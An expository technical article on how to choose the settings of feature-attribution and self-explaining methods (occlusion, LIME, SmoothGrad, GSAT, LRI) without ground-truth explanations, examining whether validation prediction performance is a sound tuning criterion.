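# Choosing the settings of explanation methods when no true explanations are available

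## Explanation methods, their settings and the missing labels

An explanation method, or explainer, is a procedure for finding which parts of an input mattered for a machine-learning model's prediction, or which features a model uses in general. Its most common output is a feature attribution, a list with one number for each feature of the input. A higher number means that the feature mattered more. A feature may be a pixel, a word, a column in a table or an atom in a molecule. Scientists and engineers use these numbers to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence, and sometimes to learn about the subject the model was built for.

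Nearly every explainer has settings, or hyperparameters, which are values that the user fixes before running it. Different settings can give different explanations of the same prediction. Developers of predictive models have a standard routine for choosing settings, but it requires known correct answers, and correct explanations are known only for a few special datasets.

### Two kinds of explainer

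A post-hoc explainer works on a trained model without changing its parameters. Occlusion is about the simplest example. The user slides a grey square across a picture and records, at each position, how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Suppose a classifier gives "tennis ball" a probability of 0.98 for the whole picture and 0.40 when the square covers the middle of the ball. That position gets a score of 0.58. The score at position i is f(x) − f(x̄ᵢ), where f is the probability the classifier gives the predicted class, x is the picture and x̄ᵢ is the picture with the square at i. The user has to choose the size of the square, its colour and the distance it moves at each step.

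A self-explaining model has its explainer built in. One part, the selector, chooses or weights the input features, a second part, the predictor, makes the prediction from the result, and developers train the two together. Miao, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Geometric Deep Learning via Learnable Randomness Injection*, built such models for point clouds, meaning data that consist of points in space, such as the hits in a particle detector or the atoms of a molecule. In the simpler of their two versions the selector gives each point v a probability pᵥ of staying in the input. A random draw keeps or deletes each point accordingly, and the predictor classifies whatever is left. Training minimises

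prediction error + β · Σᵥ KL(Bern(pᵥ) ‖ Bern(α)).

The second term is a penalty that is zero when pᵥ equals a fixed value α and grows as pᵥ moves away from α. Training drives pᵥ towards 1 for points whose deletion would hurt the prediction, while pᵥ settles near α for the other points. The final values of pᵥ are the explanation.

Both β and α are settings. Keeping a point for certain (pᵥ = 1) adds a penalty of β · ln(1/α), which is 0.69β for α = 0.5 and 0.36β for α = 0.7. A larger β raises this penalty, so fewer points end up with pᵥ near 1. Miao and colleagues tried β at 1, 0.1 and 0.01.

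### Held-out labels, and the labels nobody has

The standard way to choose a predictive model's settings is to split the data into training, validation and test sets. Developers fit the model's parameters on the training data with different settings and keep the settings that predict best on the validation data. They then measure the chosen model on the test data, which played no part in either step. This last measurement is needed because the best validation score among many tries is partly due to luck.

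Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, trained a network to spot pink fusarium, a fungal infection, in photographs of barley kernels. They used 18,828 images for training, 6,276 for validation and 6,276 for testing, and the network classified 96.23% of the test images correctly. They could train and test the network this way because grain experts had marked every kernel as infected or healthy.

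Tuning an explainer in the same way would require ground-truth explanations, a further set of labels marking the pixels that truly matter in each picture. Tětková and colleagues collected some, but on a much smaller scale. One annotator marked 173 images for fusarium and 145 for a second defect, skinned barley, and kept only images where the answer seemed obvious. Such labels are expensive, and it is not always clear what to mark. On a skinned kernel, the annotator could mark the bare area or its border, and a badly infected kernel may look unhealthy all over. The network may also use cues that no grain expert would think of marking, in which case a correct explanation of the network would look like nonsense to the expert.

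A computer can tune an explainer to any numerical measure the user chooses, but it is hard to know which measure to choose. Tětková and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that automatic tuning is not possible for explanations because there is no single measure of how good an explanation is.

### Scoring an explanation against known answers

A few datasets come with ground-truth explanations, usually because researchers designed or simulated the data. For instance, Miao and colleagues used molecules whose labels depend by construction on two chemical groups, so the atoms in those groups are the true explanation. Researchers commonly use two scores on such data.

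Explanation AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen, truly important feature has a higher score than a randomly chosen unimportant one. AUC stands for "area under the curve", which refers to another way of computing it. Suppose that only A and B truly matter among six features, and an explainer gives these scores: A 0.9, C 0.7, B 0.6, D 0.3, E 0.2, F 0.1. Two important and four unimportant features make eight pairs. A outranks all four unimportant features, while B outranks D, E and F but not C. Seven of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the explanation AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that more pairs are in the wrong order than in the right order. Many papers multiply the AUC by 100, so random scores average 50.

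Precision at k is the share of truly important features among the k with the highest scores. The top two here are A and C, one of which is truly important, so precision at 2 is 1/2. The expected precision of a random ranking equals the share of all features that are important. It is 1/3 when two features in six are important, and 21% in a particle-physics dataset that Miao and colleagues used, where about 23 points in 109 are important.

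The two scores can disagree badly. On a protein dataset, one of the self-explaining models of Miao and colleagues had an explanation AUC of 50.3, no better than chance, but a precision at 20 of 72.6%, against a random level of 45%. The top of its ranking was good, but the rest was in no useful order. So even when true explanations are available, the best setting depends on whether the user wants a short list of candidates or a full ranking.

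### True of the model, or true of the data

In the six-feature example, feature C counted as a mistake. But suppose C closely tracked B in the training data, and the model learned to use C and ignore B. An explainer that ranked C near the top would then be right about the model, but that ranking would still lower its explanation AUC.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation is true of what the model relies on. An explanation can also be true of what in the data determines the label, whatever any particular model does. *Towards Understanding Sensitive and Decisive Patterns in Explainable AI* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) measured the two separately. It calls the parts of the input that most influence a given model "sensitive patterns" and the parts that determine the label "decisive patterns". (The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Towards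 unveiling sensitive and decisive patterns in explainable AI*; the figures below come from the preprint.)

They ran thirteen explainers, eight post-hoc and five self-explaining, on three types of neural network for point clouds and four datasets from particle physics and biochemistry, with ten random seeds each. For decisive patterns they used explanation AUC or, on the protein dataset, precision at 20. For sensitive patterns they used Fidelity AUC, which needs no ground-truth explanation. This score rises when deleting the top-ranked points disrupts the model's predictions and when keeping only those points preserves them. It is averaged over selections of 20% to 90% of the input.

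The gap between the two scores is easy to see on one dataset, where the task is to tell whether a particle collision contained a certain decay into two muons and the true explanation is the set of detector hits that the muons left. These are the results for one network type, EGNN:

| Explainer | Kind | How it scores a point | Fidelity AUC | Explanation AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | post-hoc | searches for influential groups of points | 92.0 | 62.9 |
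| GradCAM | post-hoc | uses gradients at an inner layer | 93.6 | 69.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | post-hoc | averages gradients on a path from a blank input | 79.2 | 68.8 |
| GNNLRP | post-hoc | passes the prediction backwards, layer by layer | 93.4 | 86.0 |
| LRI-Gaussian | self-explaining | learns how much noise each point's position can bear | 90.9 | 92.9 |

SubgraphX found points that strongly affected the model's predictions, but it did little better than chance at finding the muon hits. LRI-Gaussian, a version of Miao and colleagues' LRI method, explains its own model, so its fidelity is not directly comparable with the others'. A version of LRI came first on decisive patterns in ten of the twelve pairings of dataset and network, and a post-hoc explainer came first in the other two. Two of the four people who ran this comparison had also designed LRI, and the datasets came from the LRI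 paper, so the size of the lead calls for some caution.

The evidence for the misalignment is better than the evidence for the ranking. Zhu and colleagues treated the true important points as if an explainer had produced them and computed their Fidelity AUC on two of the datasets, using 50 trained models for each network type. A model that relied on the true points should score high. The scores were generally low, lower than those of the post-hoc explainers, and they varied widely between models that differed only in their random seed. Some of these models were 98% accurate. Deleting points also produces inputs unlike the training data. This may partly explain the low scores, but it would not obviously explain the spread between seeds.

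When Zhu and colleagues averaged a post-hoc explainer's scores over ten models trained with different seeds, the scores' agreement with the decisive patterns rose by 7% to 13% on average, depending on the dataset. Averaging several runs of the explainer on a single model helped much less. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences in what the models had learned, and only a little from noise in the explainers.

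They also trained 150 models of widely varying accuracy for each network type and dataset. The more accurate the model, the better its explanations matched the decisive patterns, for both post-hoc and self-explaining methods. This is encouraging for using predictive accuracy as a guide, but ranking good models above poor ones is easier than choosing between settings that predict about equally well.

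Anyone choosing settings has to decide first whether the explanation should show what the model relies on or what actually determines the correct label. If a model relies on unexpected parts of the graph, a setting that makes SubgraphX more faithful to it could easily lower the explanation AUC. Whether that setting is the right choice depends on the application.

### How much the settings change

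The choice of settings would matter little if it barely affected the explanations. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested its effect on seven attribution methods, using 1,735 photographs and four image classifiers: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a "robust" version of each, trained to withstand small malicious changes to the pixels. They changed one setting at a time and compared the resulting heatmaps, which are attributions drawn over the picture.

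Occlusion is the clearest example of why settings are hard to choose. The right size for the square that hides part of the image depends on the size of the object, which the user may not know. When a tennis ball was 84 pixels wide, squares of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank heatmaps, because hiding a small part of the ball barely changed the prediction. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, larger squares gave a highlighted area bigger than the ball.

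The table gives figures for the ordinary ResNet-50. A similarity of 1 means the heatmaps are identical. Localization error measures how poorly the heatmap picks out the main object, and the number after the ± is the standard deviation across settings for a single image.

| Explainer | What changed | Similarity | Localization error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) | number of copies, 50 to 800 | 0.79 | 0.26 ± 0.11 |
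| Occlusion | square of 52, 53 or 54 pixels | 0.96 | 0.46 ± 0.12 |
| Occlusion | square of 5 to 53 pixels | 0.82 | 0.42 ± 0.28 |
| LIME (hides random sets of image segments) | random seed only | 0.56 | 0.30 ± 0.16 |
| Meaningful Perturbation (learns the smallest blur that removes the prediction) | random seed only | 0.72 | 0.27 ± 0.19 |

Changing the occlusion square by one pixel left the heatmap looking almost the same but moved the localization error by about a quarter of its mean. *SAM* reports this as about 10% of the mean in its text, but its results table supports the larger figure. Rerunning LIME with a new seed moved the error by about half its mean.

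The effect of the random seed on individual explanations went unnoticed because researchers usually report an explainer's score averaged over a whole dataset, where changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a new seed moves one image's score from 0.9 to 0.3 and another's from 0.3 to 0.9, the average stays at 0.6 even though both explanations have changed a lot. One accuracy score, Insertion, measures how fast the prediction recovers as the top-ranked pixels are restored to a blank image. Changing LIME's seed moved this score by 0.042 for a typical ResNet image. If these changes were independent across 1,735 images, the average would shift by only about 0.001. A patient or loan applicant gets a single explanation, which can vary with the seed even when the dataset average is stable.

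Some settings change the average scores because they shift the scores of most images in the same direction. The number of segments in LIME moved the dataset's mean Insertion score 130 times as much as the seed did, and the number of optimisation steps in Meaningful Perturbation moved it 74 times as much. Careful tuning of these settings could therefore be worthwhile.

Bansal and colleagues also found that sensitivity depends on the model. Accuracy scores varied 2.4 times less on average for the robust networks. Raising the blur radius in Meaningful Perturbation made heatmaps noisier for the ordinary ResNet and smoother for the robust one, so a value that suits one network may not suit another.

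Later work mostly agrees. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that results depend heavily on the baseline, the "blank" input against which many explainers compare the real one. *Green LIME* (2025) describes continuing debate over LIME's sample size and the width of the neighbourhood it samples. In *MUPAX* (2025), raising the number of steps in Integrated Gradients from 25 to 100 lowered its score, which is odd because more steps approximate the method's defining integral more closely. That paper promotes a rival explainer, so its tests of competing methods carry less weight. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) studies methods that trace predictions to training examples instead of input features, and finds that their best settings also vary across datasets and models. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) examines a further source of variation,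 the model's own settings.

The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists sensitivity to settings as a measure of explanation quality, citing six papers. However, low sensitivity is only weak evidence of a good explanation, because an explainer that returned the same heatmap for every picture, whatever its settings, would score perfectly.

Papers still differ in how they choose settings. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) runs five explainers on their default settings for fairness, with 20 noisy copies for SmoothGrad. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses 64 copies and more noise, both chosen by looking at examples. Both approaches have known weaknesses. SHAP divides a prediction among the features, and the default setting in a common version can give some features a share of exactly zero, so *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*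 (2026) switched it off. Judging by eye can mislead because, as Bansal and colleagues found, adding copies in SmoothGrad made the heatmaps of the ordinary ResNet cleaner but also more like those of a different model, the robust ResNet.

Miao and colleagues used validation prediction performance, which measures how well labels can be predicted on held-out data, to tune every explainer that had settings. These labels are the only ground truth that nearly every project already has, which raises the question of whether prediction performance is a valid basis for choosing an explainer's settings.

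## What "validation prediction performance" measures for each kind of explainer

In their ICLR 2023 paper on Learnable Randomness Injection (LRI), Miao and colleagues justified this rule by saying that tuning on explanation quality "is impossible in a real-world setting". They used classification AUC as their score, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. In the particle collision data, a positive example is a collision that contains the muon decay. Classification AUC therefore measures how well the model ranks whole collisions, not how well the detector hits inside them are ranked, which is what explanation AUC measures.

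The rule sounds like a single procedure, but some explainers make no predictions at all, and the rest predict from different inputs. The phrase can refer to any of these situations:

| What makes the prediction | What it predicts from | What the score compares it with | Do the explainer's settings change the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explaining model | the input after the selector has altered it | true labels | yes |
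| Frozen model, masked input | the parts that the explainer kept | true labels | yes |
| Frozen model, full input | the whole input | true labels | no |
| Local surrogate, such as LIME | random samples around one input | the model's own outputs | yes |
| Plain gradient method | it makes no prediction | nothing | there is no score |

### How LRI and GSAT work

LRI grew out of Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT), a method for graphs, which are nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds. Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, trained a selector to add noise to the graph and a predictor to classify the noisy result. The parts with the least noise are the explanation.

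LRI-Bernoulli, the simpler version of LRI, deletes points at random according to their keep-probabilities pᵥ. A neural network called the selector sets these probabilities. It works on a graph that joins each point to its neighbours, usually the nearest five, and deleting a point also deletes its edges. An ordinary random draw would make training impossible, because a tiny change in pᵥ usually doesn't change the draw and so gives the selector no gradient. LRI instead uses a smooth approximation to the draw, called Gumbel-softmax.

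Written out in full, the loss for one input is

CE(f(C̃), y) + β · Σᵥ [ pᵥ ln(pᵥ/α) + (1 − pᵥ) ln((1 − pᵥ)/(1 − α)) ].

Here f is the predictor, C̃ is the point cloud after the deletions and y is the true label. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that f assigns to y. The sum is the penalty from the earlier formula, with each KL term written out.

A little calculus shows what the keep-probabilities mean. Suppose the selector could set each pᵥ freely, and let bᵥ be the amount by which deleting point v raises the expected prediction error, averaged over the random draws for all the other points. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

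ln(pᵥ/(1 − pᵥ)) = ln(α/(1 − α)) + bᵥ/β.

So a point with no effect on the prediction (bᵥ = 0) settles at α, and one that makes the prediction worse settles below α. bᵥ is similar to an occlusion score, except that the rest of the input is also noisy and the predictor was trained on such inputs.

The formula also shows what β does. In their experiments Miao and colleagues applied β to the average penalty per point instead of the sum, so in a collision with 109 points each point's penalty has a weight of β/109. With α = 0.5, the keep-probabilities come out as follows:

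| Rise in prediction error if the point is deleted | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.002 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A weakly useful point looks almost like a useless one when β = 1, and exactly like a point that matters ten times as much when β = 0.01. If the bᵥ stayed fixed, changing β would alter the gaps between the points but not their order, and explanation AUC depends only on the order. In real training the bᵥ change too, because a different β makes the inputs noisier or cleaner, and the predictor may then learn to rely on different points. This is the main way β can make an explanation better or worse.

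The other setting, α, fixes how much noise the useless points receive. At 0.5, the draw is as unpredictable as possible, and Miao and colleagues advise against going lower. At 0.7, the predictor still gets a useless point 70% of the time. In both cases, it gets the important points mixed with a random subset of the useless ones, rather than the important points alone.

GSAT has the same loss, but with a keep-probability for each edge. For molecules and some other datasets, it makes the draws for nodes instead, and keeps an edge only if it keeps both of its ends. The selector and the predictor share one network apart from their last layers. The fixed value, here called r, starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.1 every ten epochs (passes through the training data) until it reaches 0.5 or 0.7. In the GSAT paper, Miao and colleagues set β to one divided by the number of edges instead of tuning it. This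 turns the sum of penalties into an average and corresponds to β = 1 in LRI. They also proved that, under strong assumptions, the true explanation is an optimal solution of the idealised problem behind this loss.

LRI-Gaussian moves points instead of deleting them. The selector gives each point a covariance matrix Σᵥ, which describes the size and direction of the random shift that the point's position will receive. The loss becomes

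CE(f(C̃), y) + β · Σᵥ KL(N(0, Σᵥ) ‖ N(0, σI)),

where the large Σᵥ in front of KL means a sum over points, KL measures how far one distribution lies from another, and N(0, σI) is noise of equal size in every direction. The setting σ therefore plays the part of α: it is the amount of noise that a point receives if its position does not matter. Points whose positions matter end up with less, and the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the overall size of the noise, gives the ranking. After shifting the points, the method has to work out each point's neighbours again. The original neighbour graph would reveal the true positions to the predictor, and the noise would then hide very little.

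### The joint score of a self-explaining model

In LRI and GSAT, the selector alters the input before the predictor receives it, so validation AUC measures how well the two parts together predict the label. Because the settings affect both parts, the score varies with them and can be used to choose among them. Among the methods the LRI paper compares against, this also applies to PointMask, another self-explaining model.

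Validation prediction performance is used to choose more than β and α. In the GSAT paper, Miao and colleagues took each self-explaining model from the epoch where this score was best, breaking ties by validation loss. They then evaluated whatever explanation the selector gave at that epoch. For LRI, the score was also used to choose between training both parts together from the start and training the predictor alone first.

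However, this score covers only the first half of the loss. Validation AUC does not include the penalty on keep-probabilities, which is what makes the model leave anything out. As β approaches zero, any point that helps the predictor even slightly gets a keep-probability near 1. The selector may then pass on almost the whole input, and the predictor can do about as well as an ordinary classifier, while the explanation marks nearly everything as important. The smallest β will not always give the highest score, because noise can improve predictions on new data, as it sometimes did in the LRI experiments. Still, a high joint score shows only that enough information about the label got through the selector, not that the selector kept the irrelevant parts out.

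Miao and colleagues do not specify whether the random noise stays on while they compute the validation score for LRI. This small omission could affect which settings are chosen. If the noise stays on, settings with more noise lose some AUC simply because the noise sometimes deletes useful points.

### A frozen model, with masked or full inputs

A post-hoc explainer leaves the model as it is, so there is no jointly trained predictor to score. Consider BernMask, which is the LRI paper's adaptation of GNNExplainer, a well-known explainer for graph networks. For each input it searches for a mask, a number mᵥ between 0 and 1 for every point, by taking 500 steps to reduce

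prediction error of the frozen model on the masked input + λ₁ · average of mᵥ + λ₂ · average entropy of mᵥ.

The λ₁ term favours small masks. The λ₂ term pushes each mᵥ towards 0 or 1, because entropy is highest at one half. A variant called BernMask-P, adapted from PGExplainer, trains a single network to produce the masks for all inputs instead of searching separately for each one.

To tune λ₁ and λ₂ on validation AUC, the user has to decide what to feed the frozen model. If it gets the full input, its predictions do not depend on the mask. The LRI paper's ordinary EGNN classifier had an AUC of 97.45 on the test collisions, and it would have the same AUC for all 18 combinations of settings that Miao and colleagues considered for BernMask. The full-input score is useful for choosing the model to explain. Miao and colleagues used it this way when they applied their post-hoc explainers to the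 classifier from the epoch with the best validation AUC.

If the frozen model gets the masked input, the score does depend on the mask and can rank the settings. In this form it is close to the fidelity scores that Zhu and colleagues used to measure what a model is sensitive to. Let A be the model's accuracy on full inputs, A_kept its accuracy on the top-ranked points alone, and A_rest its accuracy on everything else. Their two basic scores and the overall score are

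Fidelity− = A − A_kept,

Fidelity+ = A − A_rest,

Fidelity = (Fidelity+ + 1 − Fidelity−)/2 = (1 + A_kept − A_rest)/2.

For a frozen model, the full-input accuracy A is constant, so choosing the setting with the lowest Fidelity− is the same as choosing the one with the highest accuracy on masked inputs. If the model is right 80% of the time on the kept points and 60% of the time on the rest, the overall Fidelity is 0.6, and A cancels out of the sum. A user who tunes a post-hoc explainer on masked-input accuracy is therefore using a faithfulness score, even though the procedure looks the same as tuning LRI.

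A mask that keeps everything gives the same score as the full input, so tuning λ₁ on the masked-input score will tend to favour the smallest candidate value if nothing fixes the size of the mask. The Fidelity AUC of Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem by fixing the share of points to keep.

A more serious problem is that the frozen model learned from complete inputs. In the GSAT paper, Miao and colleagues point out that masked graphs follow a different distribution, so the model may fail to use information that the selected part contains. They illustrate this with BA-2Motifs, a set of artificial graphs whose class depends on whether they contain a house-shaped group of nodes or a five-node ring. The frozen models were about 100% accurate on full graphs, yet GNNExplainer's training loss stayed high and its explanations were poor. The predictor in LRI or GSAT has less of this problem because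 it trains on the noisy inputs it has to classify.

A good score can also mislead. On Mutag, a dataset about which molecules cause genetic mutations, Miao and colleagues trained PGExplainer and another mask-based method, GraphMask, on frozen models that were about 90% accurate. The two explainers found good explanations in the first five to ten epochs, while their loss was still large. Further training lowered the loss but made the explanations substantially worse. Miao and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, with the explainers finding parts of the graphs that happened to separate the classes in the training data. This is good evidence against trusting the training loss, but weaker evidence against a masked-input score on validation data, because such a score is partly meant to catch overfitting and they did not report one.

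Miao and colleagues do not specify in the LRI paper which of the two scores they used for BernMask and BernMask-P. In the appendix, they report choosing all hyperparameters by validation classification AUC, but not whether they computed it on masked or full inputs. The README of the official code release, Graph-COM's *Learnable Randomness Injection (LRI)*, directs users to a folder of tuned settings but does not name the score used to choose them. The more charitable reading is that they used masked inputs, because the score on full inputs would have been the same for every setting, and the choice would have depended on how the software breaks ties.

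In the GSAT paper from earlier in 2022, Miao and colleagues instead tuned GNNExplainer's learning rate and size penalty on validation explanation AUC, which gave it access to true explanations. For PGExplainer and GraphMask, they used the settings recommended by the original developers. They wrote that in practice post-hoc methods have "no clear metric to tune hyper-parameters". That seems right, and the LRI paper's uniform rule does not supply such a metric unless the reader knows what the frozen model received as input.

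### How well a surrogate copies the model

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) does make predictions, but not of the true labels. It explains one prediction by building a simple substitute, or surrogate, for the model in the region around that input. For tabular data it generates random samples, asks the model for its output on each, and fits a linear formula to those outputs. The coefficients of the formula are the explanation. Samples close to the input count for more, and the weight of a sample x is

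exp(−‖x − x_ref‖² / kw),

where x_ref is the input to be explained and kw is the kernel width, LIME's most important setting. At a distance of 2 from the input, a sample has a weight of 0.0003 if kw is 0.5 and 0.14 if kw is 2. A small width therefore describes the immediate surroundings of the input, and a large one describes a broad region.

The natural score for a surrogate is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the linear formula reproduces. It is a prediction score, but it measures how closely the formula matches the model, not how accurate the model is. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) used both kinds of score in *OptiLIME*. They trained a model to predict the risk of death over twenty years from 79 clinical features of 14,407 people. They tuned the model on how well it ranked people's survival in a validation set, then tuned LIME on R² against the model's own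 outputs. That R² could still have been high if the model had predicted survival badly.

R² on its own is a poor guide to the kernel width. Almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough interval, so the fit tends to improve as the width shrinks. But the samples that carry weight are then so close together that it is difficult to estimate a slope from them, and repeated runs of LIME give different coefficients. Visani and colleagues showed this trade-off with one input variable. They fitted a polynomial to 20 points from the function x·sin(x) + 10, treated the polynomial as the model, and ran LIME with many widths at every point. At each one, R² fell and stability rose as the width grew. They measured stability with an index from 0 to 1 that compares the coefficients from repeated runs. A second index, for data with several features, compares which features the runs select.

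In OptiLIME, the user sets an acceptable R², and the method looks for the largest kernel width that achieves it. It maximises a score that equals R² up to the target and 2 × target − R² above it. With a target of 0.9, a width that gives an R² of 0.85 scores 0.85, and a width that gives 0.97 scores only 0.83. The score penalises an R² above the target because a wider and more stable neighbourhood would have been good enough. In the toy example, the search tries 20 random widths and then refines the best region in 40 further steps.

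In the medical example, the resulting widths differed between two randomly chosen people. One extra year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old. These numbers are plausible, but with only two people and no known explanations to compare against, we cannot tell whether the widths were right. The argument from smooth curves also fits this example less well, since the model was built with XGBoost, which normally combines decision trees, whose output moves in steps. The target of 0.9 was only a level that Visani and colleagues considered reasonable. OptiLIME therefore replaces one setting, the kernel width, with another, an acceptable R², which is much easier to think about and carries over from one person to the next. According to *Green LIME*, a reasonable width is difficult or even impossible to specify when the shape of the model's decision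 surface is unknown, as it usually is.

R² values are also hard to compare across kernel widths. The kernel determines which samples count in the fit, so R² measures the fit over a different neighbourhood at each width. An explanation with an R² of 0.95 in a tiny neighbourhood is not necessarily more useful than one with an R² of 0.90 in a large neighbourhood.

LIME's linear fit also has a penalty that shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Visani and colleagues recommend removing it because, at small widths, the samples have so little weight that the penalty shrinks the coefficients to almost nothing. They support the recommendation with higher R² values, but a fit without a penalty always has the highest R² on the samples used to fit it. They also argue, more convincingly, that such penalties help when data are noisy, and the outputs of a fixed model contain no noise.

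### Gradient methods

A plain gradient method only computes how fast the model's output changes as each part of the input changes. In the LRI paper, GradGeo takes the gradient with respect to each point's coordinates, and GradGAM takes it with respect to the model's internal description of each point. Neither produces a second prediction to compare with a label. Miao and colleagues did not tune either method, on the grounds that they have no settings.

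Other gradient methods have settings, such as the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad or the number of steps in Integrated Gradients. Users cannot choose these by validation accuracy either, because the attributions are never used to make predictions. A user could delete the low-ranked features and run the model again, but that would be the masked-input score, which still gives the model unfamiliar inputs and still requires the user to choose how many features to keep.

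## The argument for tuning on prediction, premise by premise

For a self-explaining model, validation prediction performance is at least a well-defined score that changes with the settings. Whether a higher score is a reason to expect better explanations is another matter. The argument that it is runs as follows:

1. A test of explainers should use only information that users will have.
2. The truly important features determine the label.
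3. So a method that predicts the label well from the features it selects has found the important ones.
4. So the configuration with the better held-out score gives the better explanations.

Miao and colleagues gave the first premise as their reason for tuning LRI and competing methods this way. They came close to stating the third when they wrote, about their collision data, that a classifier that can detect the muon decay should in principle be aware of which hits the muons left. The rest of the argument is a reconstruction, but something like it has to be true for the rule to work.

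### Using only what users will have

The first premise is right for anyone who wants to know how an explainer will perform in use. Suppose a developer tries 18 configurations of an explainer on data with ground-truth explanations, keeps the one with the highest explanation AUC and reports its score of 0.90. A user without ground-truth explanations cannot repeat that search. If the other 17 configurations average 0.70, the user should expect a score closer to 0.70 than to 0.90.

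However, this premise rules out only ground-truth explanations. Users can still keep the default settings, compute faithfulness scores or check whether explanations stay the same across random seeds, just as they can measure validation accuracy.

It also excludes less than Miao and colleagues assumed. They note that data from real particle-physics experiments lack labels, so physicists have to train their models on simulations. A simulation records which particle left each hit, which is how Miao and colleagues got the true explanations for both of their collision datasets. A physicist who trains a model on simulated collisions could get true explanations the same way and use them to tune on explanation quality.

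Researchers may also have a good reason to break the rule when tuning a rival method, because giving it this advantage makes their own method's win more convincing. In the GSAT paper, Miao and colleagues tuned GNNExplainer on explanation AUC, and it still reached only 62.0 on Mutag, against 99.6 for GSAT.

### Whether the important features determine the label

In some benchmarks, the second premise is true by design, but only for positive samples. In the LRI paper, for example, a molecule is positive only if it contains both chemical groups. A negative molecule lacks at least one of the groups, and a negative collision contains only background hits. These inputs are negative because something is absent, so no set of their atoms or hits explains the label. Miao and colleagues therefore had true explanations only for positive samples and measured explanation quality only on those. Classification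 AUC, however, compares positives with negatives, so a setting that makes the model better at recognizing background collisions will raise the validation score even if the explanations of the positive collisions stay the same.

The premise is only approximately true for the protein data, where the label is whether a protein and a small molecule bind tightly. Miao and colleagues marked as important every amino acid within 15 ångströms of the small molecule, along with those in direct contact with it, an average of 132 out of 340. They write that affinity should "largely depend" on this region. A model might well need only a few of the 132, and it also receives the small molecule as input. With an EGNN network, LRI-Gaussian had a classification AUC of 87.5 on this dataset, but its explanation AUC was no better than chance.

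### Other features can predict the label too

The third premise has a reasonable defence. A selector that chose features related to the label only by chance in the training data would do badly on held-out data, so good held-out prediction means that the selector passed on real information about the label. If only one set of features carried that information, the selector must have found it.

The second premise implies only that the true features are sufficient for prediction. To conclude that a good predictor has found them, we also need to know that nothing else would have been sufficient, which is a much stronger claim.

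A model can sometimes predict accurately from only part of the true explanation. In the collision data each muon leaves about 12 hits, and Miao and colleagues accept that a model may classify well if it captures the track of either muon. Suppose an explainer ranks one muon's 12 hits at the top and scatters the other muon's 11 randomly among the background. Its explanation AUC is (12 × 1 + 11 × 0.5)/23, or 0.76, however accurate the predictions are.

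Features that accompany the true ones can also be enough to predict the label, or nearly enough. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, discuss the task of predicting a beer's appearance rating from its review, where the true explanation is what the reviewer wrote about appearance. Because a good brand tends to both look and taste good, comments on taste predict the appearance rating as well. A selector that starts by selecting irrelevant words can lower its prediction error by shifting towards either kind of comment, and it may get stuck on taste. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, describe the limiting case, in which two passages are so closely correlated that they contribute about equally to accuracy and methods that select by prediction cannot identify the true one.

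Liu and colleagues assume that the true cause usually predicts at least as well as the features correlated with it, so with unlimited data, taste should not score higher than appearance on held-out data. Appearance may score only slightly higher, though, and a small gap is easy to miss with a validation set of ordinary size.

Their remedy is to examine the words left after the selected ones are removed. Removing the comments on taste doesn't make the rest of the review worse at predicting the rating, because the comments on appearance are still there, but removing the comments on appearance does. Training a selector to make the remaining words uninformative improved the overlap with human-marked words by up to 10.4% over several recent methods that maximise prediction. This is fairly direct evidence that prediction from the selected words was the wrong thing to maximise.

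### What the GSAT theorem proves

The most serious attempt to support the third premise is Theorem 4.1 in the GSAT paper. It uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(A) is the uncertainty about A, in bits. The mutual information I(A; B) is the average number of bits by which learning A reduces the uncertainty about B. A vertical bar means "given", so H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains after learning B.

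Let G be the input graph, Y its label and S the part that the selector passes on. Suppose every graph contains a true pattern P with Y = f(P) + ε, where f is an invertible function and the noise ε is independent of G. According to the theorem, choosing S = P then maximises

I(S; Y) − β · I(S; G)

for any β from 0 to 1. The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalises information retained from the graph.

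The proof rewrites this expression. Since S comes from G, it has no information about the label that G lacks, so

I(S; Y) = I(G; Y) − I(G; Y | S).

The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(S; G) = I(G; Y) + I(G; S | Y) − I(G; Y | S).

Substituting both, the objective becomes

(1 − β) · I(G; Y) − (1 − β) · I(G; Y | S) − β · I(G; S | Y).

The first term does not depend on S. The second subtracts the label information missing from S, and the third subtracts the information S contains about the graph beyond the label. Neither quantity can be negative, so any selection that makes both zero maximizes the expression. Miao and colleagues argue that both are zero for the true pattern.

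If this is right, the true pattern is a maximum, but it need not be the only one. The theorem is about prediction minus a penalty, while validation accuracy measures prediction alone. This corresponds to β = 0, which removes the third term. The true pattern then ties with the pattern plus ten irrelevant nodes and with the whole graph, because none of them leaves any label information behind. So the theorem supports training with the penalty, but not choosing settings afterwards by a score that omits it.

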